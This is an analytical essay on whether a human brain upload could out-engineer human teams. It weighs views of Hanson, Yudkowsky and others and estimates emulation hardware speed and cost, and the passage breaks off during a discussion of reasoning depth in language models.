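# Could a human mind running on silicon make technological leaps that a team of engineers could not?

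## The claim, and what would count as a technological leap

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how it might be done. Researchers would first learn how each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) changes its state in response to its neighbours. They would then take apart one brain, record every unit with its state and connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting software to a new machine, because a programmer who knows the language can move a program without understanding how it works. The makers of an upload could therefore emulate a working engineer with very little idea of how that engineer thinks.

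Human-level AI is the wider term for an AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable human, whether or not it was copied from a brain. Forecasters want a definition they can check. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, started from a definition by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires the machine to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Open Philanthropy set "most" at 95% of the occupations that US government statisticians list. A single upload would fail that test, since no person can do 95% of jobs. The dispute here needs a narrower definition: a mind that runs on a computer and does engineering about as well as a capable human engineer.

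### The dispute

The strong claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the laws of physics "permit the existence of geniuses" who think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions or billions of times faster. Such minds would not need food or rest, and they could duplicate themselves and share what each duplicate had learned. These advantages do not depend on any improvement in the quality of the thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing what physics allows rather than forecasting what the first upload could do, and they say they are not estimating what a full simulation of real neurons would take.

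In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave an older and more useful formulation by asking at which stage of its growth, if any, an AI could generate new technology "of the sort that human civilizations seem to invent 'over time'", and how quickly. He left the stage open. In the same paper he wrote that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and that he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware. So the best-known advocate of sudden leaps does not claim they would come from a human-level mind that merely runs fast, though some people attribute that view to him.

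Yudkowsky also wrote out the opposing case, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. On this view, the world economy already consists of smart agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Moving such agents from carbon to silicon gives no reason to expect anything different. One AI alongside seven billion people, even at human level, adds only a tiny fraction of the total progress in computer science. The writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument, which the novelist William Hertling (2014) reports in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam argued that the first human-level AI would be no smarter than the accumulated intelligence of the many tens of thousands of scientists who built it.

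Hertling accepts that, but replies that it is true only on the first day. Suppose the first such mind needs 10,000 computers. If computing power keeps doubling every eighteen months, the same mind will need about 100 computers ten years later and one computer ten years after that. A room of 10,000 computers could then run 10,000 such minds, or one mind up to 10,000 times as fast. The argument doesn't require a sudden takeoff, but it does depend on computing power continuing to double at that rate.

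Hanson thinks uploads would transform the economy, because a firm could copy a trained worker as fast as factories could make new hardware. In his later growth models, the world economy doubles in months. According to Yudkowsky, though, Hanson doubts that any one mind or project would matter much by itself.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the premise that a human mind could run on silicon. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that only human-like tissue will give very human-like thought in real time, and that as the tissue gets closer to the real thing, it becomes cheaper to make a human, which takes nine months. The question of technological leaps arises only if he is wrong, at least for the kind of thought that engineering needs.

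### Three readings of "leap"

People on both sides misunderstand each other because they use "leap" in three senses. It can mean earlier arrival, where the mind gets a result sooner than human engineers would have. It can mean a result out of reach, which human engineers would not have got in any practical time. It can also mean a jump above the trend, where a measure of performance that has been climbing steadily gains many years' worth of progress in one step.

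A claim about a technological leap needs a measure. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad says that a singularity claim should specify a quantity and assert that its growth will accelerate, and that this acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history. He examines the general intelligence of artificial agents, which is hard to put a number on. Engineering has quantities that are easier to measure.

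All three also need a comparison team, meaning the group of human engineers we measure the mind against. An invented example shows how much the answer depends on which team is chosen. A company wants an electric aircraft motor with twice the power per kilogram of the best one on sale. Across the industry, that figure has been rising by 5% a year, so the whole field of some 20,000 engineers will double it in about 14 years. Working alone, a single firm of 10,000 engineers would need 20 years, and a team of ten would need about 600. These invented figures assume that, because of crowding, a thousand times as many people work only about thirty times as fast. A computer-based mind, whose advantages we leave open for now, delivers the motor in 7 years in one version of the example and in 30 years in another.

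| Comparison team | Time the team needs | If the mind takes 7 years | If the mind takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten engineers | 600 years | Result out of reach for the team | Result out of reach for the team |
| A firm of 10,000 | 20 years | 13 years earlier | 10 years later |
| The whole field of 20,000 | 14 years | 7 years earlier, perhaps a jump | 16 years later |

The right-hand column matters most. A mind that takes 30 years has done something ten engineers could never do, and an advocate could truthfully call that a leap. It is also slower than a firm that any large investor could have hired. Both sides have their facts right, but they are comparing the mind with different teams.

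The "perhaps" in the bottom row matters too, because whether there is a jump depends on how the mind releases its improvements. After 7 years at 5%, the industry's best motor is about 1.4 times as good as today's, so revealing a motor twice as good as today's all at once would be a jump worth another seven years of progress. But the mind might release its improvements year by year. The industry's figure would then rise by about 10% a year instead of 5%, with no jump, even though the industry would have the same motor on the same date.

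Earlier arrival is the least dramatic reading, but it could still be harmful. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases much of its concern on pace alone, because problems that institutions could handle over decades become dangerous when they all arrive in a much shorter time. This can happen even if human engineers could have made every invention involved.

Headcount is a poor guide to which team makes a fair comparison. Yudkowsky remarks that a ten-person startup often appears about as innovative as a ten-thousand-person corporation, which, if true, would bring the top two rows of the table much closer together. He gives this as an impression, without data, and adds that the sociology of science is not really his field. At the other extreme, the economist Glen Weyl would count more or less everybody as part of the team. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and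 reframing superintelligence* (2025), Weyl told an audience at Harvard that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years.

Weyl's view implies a different comparison. An upload would be part of the field, since it would learn from the same papers as everyone else, buy the same parts and hand its results to the same industry. For anyone who cares about the world's technology, the most informative comparison is therefore between the field with the upload and the field without it. Comparing the upload with ten engineers answers the smaller question of whether one company should buy an upload or hire a team.

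### The base case

Take one upload of one competent engineer. It runs at human speed, nobody copies it, and nobody alters it. What does the employer gain?

The upload tires as the original person did, because it reproduces that person's brain. It has no commute, so an engineer who used to work forty hours a week and travel for five could now work forty-five, an eighth more. Even if the upload worked all sixteen waking hours every day, its 112 hours a week would equal those of 2.8 ordinary engineers. Removing the need for sleep, which would already alter the original brain, would raise this to 168 hours, or 4.2 engineers. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's list of the inefficiencies of human science, which counts the hours when scientists are not at work as "a small integer factor". The sleepless upload would add 42% to the working hours of a team of ten engineers, but only 0.04% to those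 of a firm of ten thousand.

The figure could also be below one. Hanson expected early uploads, with crude artificial eyes and fingers, to do well at writing novels or doing mathematics, where those are good enough. Finding out why a prototype motor overheats may require better hands. Hanson also pointed out that most of what people learn about a job comes from watching and working with colleagues, at the colleagues' pace.

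An upload gets some advantages just from running on a computer. Hanson lists backups, which protect against accidental death, and travel by ordinary communication lines. These help the upload more than the design office. A very long working life would eventually help the office, but at human speed a century of experience takes a century to acquire, and Hanson thought a mind might fill up or go mad after a few hundred or thousand subjective years.

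The sceptics are therefore right that moving a mind from carbon to silicon gives it almost no advantage by itself. Any leap has to come from something the move makes possible: speed, copying, insight or self-improvement.

A faster computer can run the same mind faster, giving it more hours of thought per hour of outside time. A second computer can run a copy, which is already trained and doesn't need a childhood or a degree. Insight depends on whose brain was uploaded. An upload of an exceptional engineer might see what a whole team had missed, but so might the living engineer, whom the firm could have hired. The upload helps with insight mainly if the person is dead, unavailable or needed in several places at once.

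Self-improvement is the most speculative of the four. The usual story begins with a "seed AI" whose general problem-solving abilities slightly exceed those of humans, and which sets about designing better AIs. This summary comes from François Chollet, a sceptical AI researcher, and is quoted in Yudkowsky's response to him, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). An upload of a competent engineer, by contrast, starts a little below that level. It is also difficult to improve, because its makers ported it without understanding it.

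### Today's AI systems as evidence

Nobody can test any of this on an upload. Mikhail Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, notes that brain scanning has reached the fly, with 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses, which is far short of a zebrafish. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are the nearest substitute. Like an upload, they produce text and code much faster than a person can, and an operator with enough chips can start a thousand instances of one model as easily as ten. But their developers did not copy them from anyone. Engineers found, as Belkin puts it, that intelligence could be "grown" from large volumes of data and computation. No model therefore has a human life history, such as twenty years in one trade and memories of which prototypes failed and why. The models' abilities are also uneven, whereas an upload would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as the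 person it came from. Kelly described this unevenness in 2017, when he wrote that the machines of the day beat people on some dimensions of thought and fell well behind on others, and that no one machine would do everything better.

Because of these differences, results from language models could understate or overstate what an upload could do. If a thousand instances of a model fail to produce a good new design, the model may lack judgement that an experienced engineer would have, uploaded or not. If they succeed, it may be because the model has absorbed more technical literature than any human could read in a lifetime, which an upload would not start with. The evidence applies best to uploads where the limit lies outside the mind. For example, an endurance trial that runs for six weeks on a test rig takes just as long whether a language model, an upload or a person needs the result.

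## How fast an upload could run, and what it would cost

The claim that an upload could think a million times faster than a person usually rests on the speed of components. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second, making it millions of times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more cautiously in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They assume that a fast neuron spikes 100 times a second, allow a thousand transistor operations for the work of one spike, and conclude that a machine could emulate human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky has also used heat to argue for a millionfold speedup. Neurons give off about a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as the physical minimum for a one-bit operation, so he thinks it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster without any exotic kind of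 computer.

Neither argument gives the speed of a machine that someone could build, because no computer has a processor for every neuron. Each chip has to simulate millions of neurons, and it spends much of its time fetching data from memory or waiting for other chips. Ege Erdil's essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that total computation per second is a better guide to what an AI can do than clock speed.

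Clock speed would matter a lot if every connection had its own circuit. A commenter on Erdil's essay estimated the hardware this would take for a language model with 175 billion connections. The H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing power, has the equivalent of about 564,000 circuits that multiply and add. One circuit per connection would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, and the result would run one to two million times faster than a brain. By the same reckoning, a million-fold speedup is conceivable for an upload of a brain with 100 trillion synapses, but it would take the silicon of about 180 million H100s.

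The computer's size would also slow the upload down. A fast nerve fibre carries signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal crosses 15 centimetres of brain in 1.5 milliseconds. Signals in cables travel at more than half the speed of light, over a million times faster. But a computer that fills a hall might need 100 metres of cable. A signal would cross that in about 0.7 microseconds, only about 2,000 times quicker than crossing the brain.

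### What researchers have mapped and simulated

A realistic estimate of an upload's speed and cost has to start from what neuroscientists know how to model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field animal by animal. It uses "emulation" only for a model that produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal steps as the brain, and "simulation" for one that only gets the outputs right.

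| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Predict neural responses in feeding and grooming |
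| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Detailed pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized networks with statistical wiring |

A wiring diagram is probably not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the worm's (top row) in 1986 and still have no faithful emulation of the animal. A diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, or how each cell responds. Zanichelli and colleagues note that inferring function from structure is still an unsolved problem, and that researchers rarely have structural and functional data from the same animal.

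The bottom row depends mostly on labour and money. In the human sample, software identified about 16,000 cells, but people had fully checked only 104 of them, and correcting a single neuron took an expert more than three and a half hours. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For the mouse, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human checking. AI is quickly reducing the cost of checking. One recent system raised checking throughput 84-fold on good images. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the 2025 survey, still puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

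Most of the models also leave out learning. Synapses in a living brain grow stronger or weaker over minutes, hours and days, and neuroscientists think these changes, called long-term plasticity, are how memories last. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost of two designs for a human emulation, but neither includes long-term plasticity, so neither could form new memories. The rules that govern these changes are hard to discover because the microscopes that can map whole circuits synapse by synapse work on dead tissue, so nobody can use them to watch the same circuit change over a week.

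For an engineer, having fixed synapses would be a worse defect than being slow. Such an upload might give a sensible answer about motor windings, but by the afternoon it would have forgotten the morning's test results.

### The largest simulations

Researchers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. Scans of one co-author's brain provided the size of each small region and the likelihood of connections between regions. The individual connections were guesses based on those likelihoods, so the result was not an upload of that person.

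In Lu and colleagues' simulation, one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times, and 118.8 seconds at 30. The figure of 1/120 of real time cited in discussions of uploads comes from the slowest of these three runs. But the simulation was much easier to compute than a real brain would be. Lu and colleagues treated each neuron as a single point and gave it an average of at most 1,000 inputs, while a real neuron can have 10,000. They also left out signal delays and learning, and they updated the network only once per millisecond, which is coarse.

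Earlier simulations were even slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a simulation of 65 billion neurons that ran 388 times slower than real time on an IBM supercomputer. A model of the human cerebellum ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K computer. These models differ too much to infer a trend from them.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest brain simulation so far, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses running on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Its headline results concern scale and efficiency rather than speed relative to a living brain. Because the simulated synapses are random and never change, the program can save memory by regenerating each one from a seed number when a spike arrives, instead of storing it. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to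 21.8% of the baseline. Regenerating synapses wouldn't help an upload, because its synapses would hold one person's memories and couldn't be generated randomly.

### The speed limit, step by step

If someone had the map and the rules for an upload, the memory it needed would determine how many mid-2020s chips it had to run on. Suppose each of its 100 trillion synapses takes 16 bytes, enough for three numbers describing its present state and one identifying the neuron it connects to. The upload would then need 1.6 petabytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the upload would fill 20,000 of them.

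Other figures support this. The companion website to the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts human-scale memory at one to three petabytes, which would mean 12,500 to 37,500 chips. The smallest part of LineShine that could hold the whole-brain model had about 2.7 petabytes. Learning would increase the memory needed, perhaps doubling it, because the model would have to store each synapse's recent history. Deleting the weakest synapses would reduce it, though nobody has shown that a brain model still works properly afterwards.

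Simulators typically update every neuron once per 100 microseconds of brain time. The steps must run in order because each depends on the last, so an upload running at N times real time has 100/N microseconds to finish each step.

With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost of two designs. The more detailed one divides every neuron into five compartments and needs about 3.45 million arithmetic operations per neuron per second of brain time, or 345 per step. Each chip therefore does about 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 can do at most about 130 trillion operations of this kind per second, so the neurons alone take about 11 microseconds per step.

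| Speed | Time available per step | Time the neurons take | Left for synapses and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100 microseconds | 11 | 89 |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | 11 | 9 |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | 11 | None |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | 11 | None |

So this fleet could run at about five times real time but not ten. The obstacle to reaching ten is money. With 40,000 chips, each would simulate half as many neurons and finish in under 6 microseconds, leaving about 4 microseconds for everything else.

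At 100 times real time, adding more chips stops helping because the chips have to exchange messages about which neurons have fired. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a single hop across LineShine's network, which is longer than the whole time step at that speed. Signals take time to travel in a real brain too, and in their model the average delay was about 76 steps, so most messages can take longer than one step to arrive without doing any harm. A designer could exploit these delays further by keeping neighbouring neurons on the same chip. But the delays can only absorb so much. When Feng and colleagues spread a model of half a brain over twice as many nodes, from 9,216 to 18,432, its scaling efficiency fell from 93% to 71%, because the computing no longer took long enough to cover the time spent sending messages.

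All of this assumes nearly perfect software that runs the chips at their peak rate, which looks like the weakest part of the fivefold estimate. CerebroSim sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations a second, roughly 1% of its nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 quintillion. With its simple neurons, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, and more detailed neurons would keep them busier. But even at 10% of peak, the neurons in the table would take about 110 microseconds a step, and the upload would fall behind real time.

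At its fastest, the run by Lu and colleagues took 65 milliseconds per step. An upload running at five times real time would have to finish each step in 20 microseconds, over 3,000 times faster, and its neurons would be more complicated. Newer chips would close some of that gap, since Lu and colleagues used cards with only 16 gigabytes of memory.

Better software would have to close much of the remaining gap, in particular by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. A program that reads all 100 trillion synapses at every step would have to move 16 million terabytes a second. An H100 can move about three, so this would take over five million chips. Zanichelli and colleagues expect spike-driven updates to cut the computing by a couple of orders of magnitude, but they note that most simulation software for graphics chips still can't do them.

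Five times real time is therefore closer to an upper limit for the detailed design on 20,000 such chips than to a forecast of the first upload's speed.

### The price of an hour of thought

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. An hour of the upload's thought therefore costs $40,000 at real time and $8,000 at five times real time. If a senior engineer costs $200 an hour, the upload is between 40 and 200 times as expensive. Across the range of one to three petabytes, the rental cost is $25,000 to $75,000 an hour.

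Running the upload faster costs almost nothing extra until it reaches the limit of the chips that hold it. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same memory, so slowing down saves very little once memory is the main cost. The owner has to rent 20,000 chips just to hold the upload, and at real time their arithmetic circuits would be mostly idle, so it makes sense to run the upload as fast as those chips allow. Beyond that point, doubling the speed means doubling the number of chips, and an hour of thought still costs about $8,000.

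Prices will fall, but probably more slowly than Hertling's doubling of computing power every eighteen months would suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, the American supercomputer of 2024. Processing power rose about 42,400-fold between the two, but memory, which an upload needs most, rose only 540-fold. If the memory a given sum can buy grew at that same rate, the price of an upload would take about twelve years to fall 40-fold, enough to match the engineer's cost.

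### Cheaper ways to run a mind

Simpler neuron models need much less arithmetic. The simplest common one treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with incoming current, and the neuron fires when the level reaches a threshold. This model needs between 4 and 40 operations per millisecond, against hundreds or more than a thousand for a model that follows the flow of ions through the cell membrane. With the simple model, arithmetic becomes almost negligible in the table above, and the network limits the speed. Using steps of one millisecond would allow ten times as long to complete each step. In theory, an upload built this way could run at 100 times real time or more.

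No one knows whether an upload built from simpler neurons would still be the same engineer. The plain model leaves out bursts of firing and everything that happens in a neuron's branches. Lu and colleagues found that, compared with much finer steps, one-millisecond steps produced errors of around 5% in the neurons' voltages within a second, and that the errors tended to grow over longer runs. Simpler neurons also don't reduce the memory that the synapses need, so the hourly rent stays about the same.

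Custom chips address the memory problem more directly by placing memory beside the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point, a machine at Sandia National Laboratories built from such chips, holds 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would have as many neurons as the brain, but reaching 100 trillion synapses would take about 780. The approach is young, and a company building uploads would surely design more suitable hardware. That hardware would still have to connect distant brain regions, which Lu and colleagues name as an obstacle for these chips too.

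A third possibility is distillation, training a smaller neural network to imitate the upload. This might work well for the next few seconds of behaviour. But an engineer's value lies in learning from failed designs and changing their mind over months, and capturing that could mean running the expensive original for months or years to produce the training data. The copy might also resemble the person only on the surface. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one the diary doesn't mention. A distilled engineer could similarly invent a reason why a past prototype failed.

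How much computation could be saved depends on what one thinks the brain is computing. The 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave estimates from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second, depending on how much biological detail an emulation has to include. The detailed design above needs about 10<sup>19</sup> if it updates every synapse at every step.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a far lower estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he judged that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. An H100 reaches about that rate on the matrix arithmetic that AI models use. If Carlsmith is right, and someone finds the right program, the processing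 for a human-level mind might cost about $2 an hour.

That condition is far from certain, and Carlsmith was asking a different question: how much computing it takes to do what a brain does, by any method. An upload has to do it the way one particular brain does. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his figure but warns that neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any such estimate involves a translation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the range in the literature at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> and chooses 10<sup>16</sup> explicitly as a unit of comparison, without promising that this much computing would reproduce a mind. The low figures are therefore a reason to expect human-level AI to be cheap to run, but much weaker evidence that uploads would be.

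### AI models, which have no neurons to copy

Language models have taken the route suggested by Carlsmith's estimate. Their developers could choose designs that suit the chips, using large blocks of regular arithmetic instead of trillions of scattered connections. A leading model might occupy 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 chips that hold one upload could run more than a thousand instances of it at once.

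A 2,000-word technical memo is about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, a typical price for a leading model, the memo costs 3 to 9 cents to write. At 50 tokens a second, it takes a minute. If the model first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the memo costs $1 to $3 and takes about half an hour. A person might spend four hours on the same memo. An upload of that person, running at five times real time, would take 48 minutes and cost $32,000.

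The comparison doesn't measure which memo is better. Speeds can only be compared on a particular task done to a particular standard, so a general ratio of "thinking speed" between a model and a person would mean very little. A pocket calculator, for example, is faster than both at long division. On many tasks, a model that writes 200 times faster than an engineer may still need several attempts, or may never succeed. But where a model can do the work, it is already faster than a detailed upload on the same kind of chips could be, at a tiny fraction of the price.

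## What faster thinking adds

Suppose an upload runs at five times real time. It is no smarter than the engineer it came from, nobody copies it, and its work needs only thought. Five human engineers could supply the same number of hours. Whether the upload beats them depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence.

Yudkowsky describes the economic resource of time as the ability of events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. The serial depth of a piece of work is the number of steps that must be done in sequence because each needs the result of the one before.

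Some steps in designing an aircraft motor have to be done in order. An engineer can't choose the cooling system before knowing how much heat the windings give off, and if the cooling channels take up too much room, the engineer has to change the windings. Other parts of the job can mostly be done in parallel. For example, ten people can check ten housing shapes on the same morning.

Suppose a design takes 1,000 steps, each a day's work for one engineer. The table gives the shortest possible times, assuming the teams lose no time to meetings or mistakes.

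| Steps that must come in order | Five engineers | A hundred engineers | One mind at 5 times speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 days | 10 days | 200 days |
| 100 | 200 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 500 | 500 days | 500 days | 200 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 days | 1,000 days | 200 days |

If a project takes T days of work in total and its longest chain of dependent steps takes D days, a mind running at N times human speed needs T/N days, and no team of any size can finish in less than D days. The fast mind therefore beats every possible team only when the chain makes up more than 1/N of the work, which is a fifth at five times speed and a hundredth at a hundred times. Even then, it finishes at most N times as fast as the best possible team.

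Speed alone only gets a mind to the same results sooner. It puts a result out of a team's reach only when the steps of thought that must happen in order would take longer than anyone would wait. Steps that take 200 years at human speed would take 40 years at five times that speed and two years at a hundred times.

The brain performs few steps in sequence. A neuron fires about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row, even if billions of neurons take part. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule. Over an eight-hour day, it allows about 2.9 million steps. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary processor of 2013 could perform about 10<sup>14</sup> in a day, but an upload's computer uses those steps to simulate neurons. At five times human speed, an upload experiences five working days,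 or about 14 million neural steps, in each day outside.

### Why Intel doesn't double its researchers

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence that real engineering has a lot of serial depth comes from the chip maker Intel. When he wrote, Intel was spending about 17% of its sales on research and development. It could have doubled its research staff, with difficulty, to try to bring out new chips twice as fast, but it had not. He infers that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that depend on other discoveries it had yet to make. If all the discoveries had been within one step of what its researchers already knew, twice as many researchers would have found them in half the time, and Intel would have been planning to cut its research budget once they ran out.

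In a footnote, Yudkowsky reports Carl Shulman's objection that Intel might be waiting for discoveries made outside the company. The chain of discoveries would then be just as long, but Intel would control only part of it. Suppose the chain takes ten years, with Intel and outsiders making alternate discoveries that take five years in total for each. A mind running at five times human speed inside Intel would cut Intel's five years to one, but the whole chain would still take six.

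Intel may also have more ordinary reasons not to double its research staff. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, which it has to earn back before the next generation makes it obsolete. Twice as many researchers might also get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate each other's work. Intel's hiring is evidence that doubling the staff doesn't pay, but we can't tell from it how much of the reason is that some research steps have to wait for earlier ones.

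### One mind doing five jobs

A mind running at five times human speed can do five engineers' jobs in turn. In one calendar day, it can do a day's work on the windings, another on the cooling, and so on through all five jobs. It needs no meetings or handovers, and because the same mind chooses the magnets and works out how to cool them, the two jobs can't suffer from a misunderstanding between engineers. Five engineers can't always replace the faster mind, because they can't do five days' work in one day if each day's work depends on the day before.

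Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "The World" to show how much groups lose when their members have to share ideas across separate minds. Over fifty thousand people took part on the World's side. About five thousand voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. They played far better than their best individual could have, and Kasparov said he had never worked so hard, but he won after 62 moves over four months. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the other side's discussion forum, which weakens the example a good deal. Kasparov was also a better player than his opponents, so the game can't show what an average mind would gain from five times as long to think.

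Pure mathematics comes closest to needing only thought. In 2013, Yudkowsky described it as limited only by how fast researchers think, and gave Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of the field's depth. Wiles worked on the proof for about seven years, mostly alone. At five times the speed, that work would take about 17 months, and at a hundred times, less than four weeks. Seven mathematicians probably could not have done the same work in one year. But Wiles's first version had a gap, which he closed with the help of a former student, Richard Taylor.

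Five specialists also arrive already trained. Suppose the motor needs five specialties, the upload knows one of them, and each of the others takes four years to learn. The upload's sixteen years of study would take more than three calendar years at five times speed and about two months at a hundred times. On a single project, the slower upload could easily lose its whole advantage to training. Over a long career the training would be worth the time, if one human memory could retain all five specialties.

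Speed does not remove the upload's need for rest either, although at a hundred times real time a fortnight's holiday is over in three and a half hours. Isolation might be a bigger problem. If a colleague takes a day to answer a question, the upload waits five days at five times speed and more than three months at a hundred times. Its operator could prevent boredom by pausing it until the answer came. If it keeps working instead, it may base three months of design work on a mistake that a colleague at the next desk would have noticed in the first hour. Nobody knows how a human mind would cope with years of work in which everyone else seems almost frozen.

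### Speed and intelligence

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow very rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. If a simulated mind and its simulated surroundings speed up by the same factor, the mind notices no difference. If only the mind speeds up, the world slows down from its point of view. The mind gets less new information per hour of thought but has longer to think about each piece. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, though he suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

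The distinction between speed and intelligence isn't always sharp, as games show. A perfect player of noughts and crosses gains nothing from more time, because no better move exists. In chess, a program that searches further usually plays better, so more computing looks like more intelligence. Engineering is probably more like chess, since there is nearly always a better design to find. But a chess program has a method for turning extra time into better moves, and an engineer who has run out of ideas may not have one.

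Hutter remarks that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Yudkowsky similarly says that the species that dominates the planet isn't the one with the fastest neurons, which helps to explain why he doesn't count sped-up humans as superintelligences. When he imagines a fast AI producing new technology, he compares it to a high-speed civilisation shut in a box with slow internet access, so he is imagining a great many minds as well as a lot of speed.

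A human mind might also be unable to solve some problems in any amount of time. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* rules this out with a "General Intelligence Theorem", under which any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so the story has fast minds but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky thinks the idea comes from the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, which implies that even a very simple general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory.

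He answers with the example of someone who cannot learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. If this person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, one symbol at a time, on an endless paper tape. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person moving the symbols still would not.

The simulation would also be extremely slow. If a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, as Carlsmith estimated, a person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of von Neumann's thought. The same person running a hundred times faster would need about 320,000 years.

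Yudkowsky concedes, in Egan's favour, that all the future technologies we can imagine seem to require no more than human-level abstraction. He doesn't think this is strong evidence, and it can't be, because nobody could list the technologies that humans are unable to imagine. In practice, an upload is more likely to be held back by the original engineer's own limits. If the engineer could never learn control theory, the upload won't either, at any speed, whereas a team of ten is more likely to include somebody who can.

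### Longer thought against more attempts

Language models offer a way to test depth against width. Before answering, a model can write one long chain of reasoning in which each line builds on the last, or it can make many separate attempts, from which one is chosen by a vote or a test. Researchers have compared the two methods many times since early 2025, often giving each the same amount of computation.

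The clearest advantage of long chains of reasoning appears in a puzzle designed to need them. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models a jumbled list of links that form two separate paths, and asked which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given start. They proved that if each path has 100 links, an idealised solver that looks up one point at a time can always find the answer with 99 lookups, but does no better than a coin toss with 49 or fewer. For a harder version with branching paths, they proved that the number of short attempts needed to reach a reliable answer by vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

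They then trained small models on the branching puzzle. A model trained to write out its whole search, including the wrong turns, always found a valid path. At the hardest setting, a model trained to write only the shortest path never found one, and a model trained to write some direct path found one 11% of the time.

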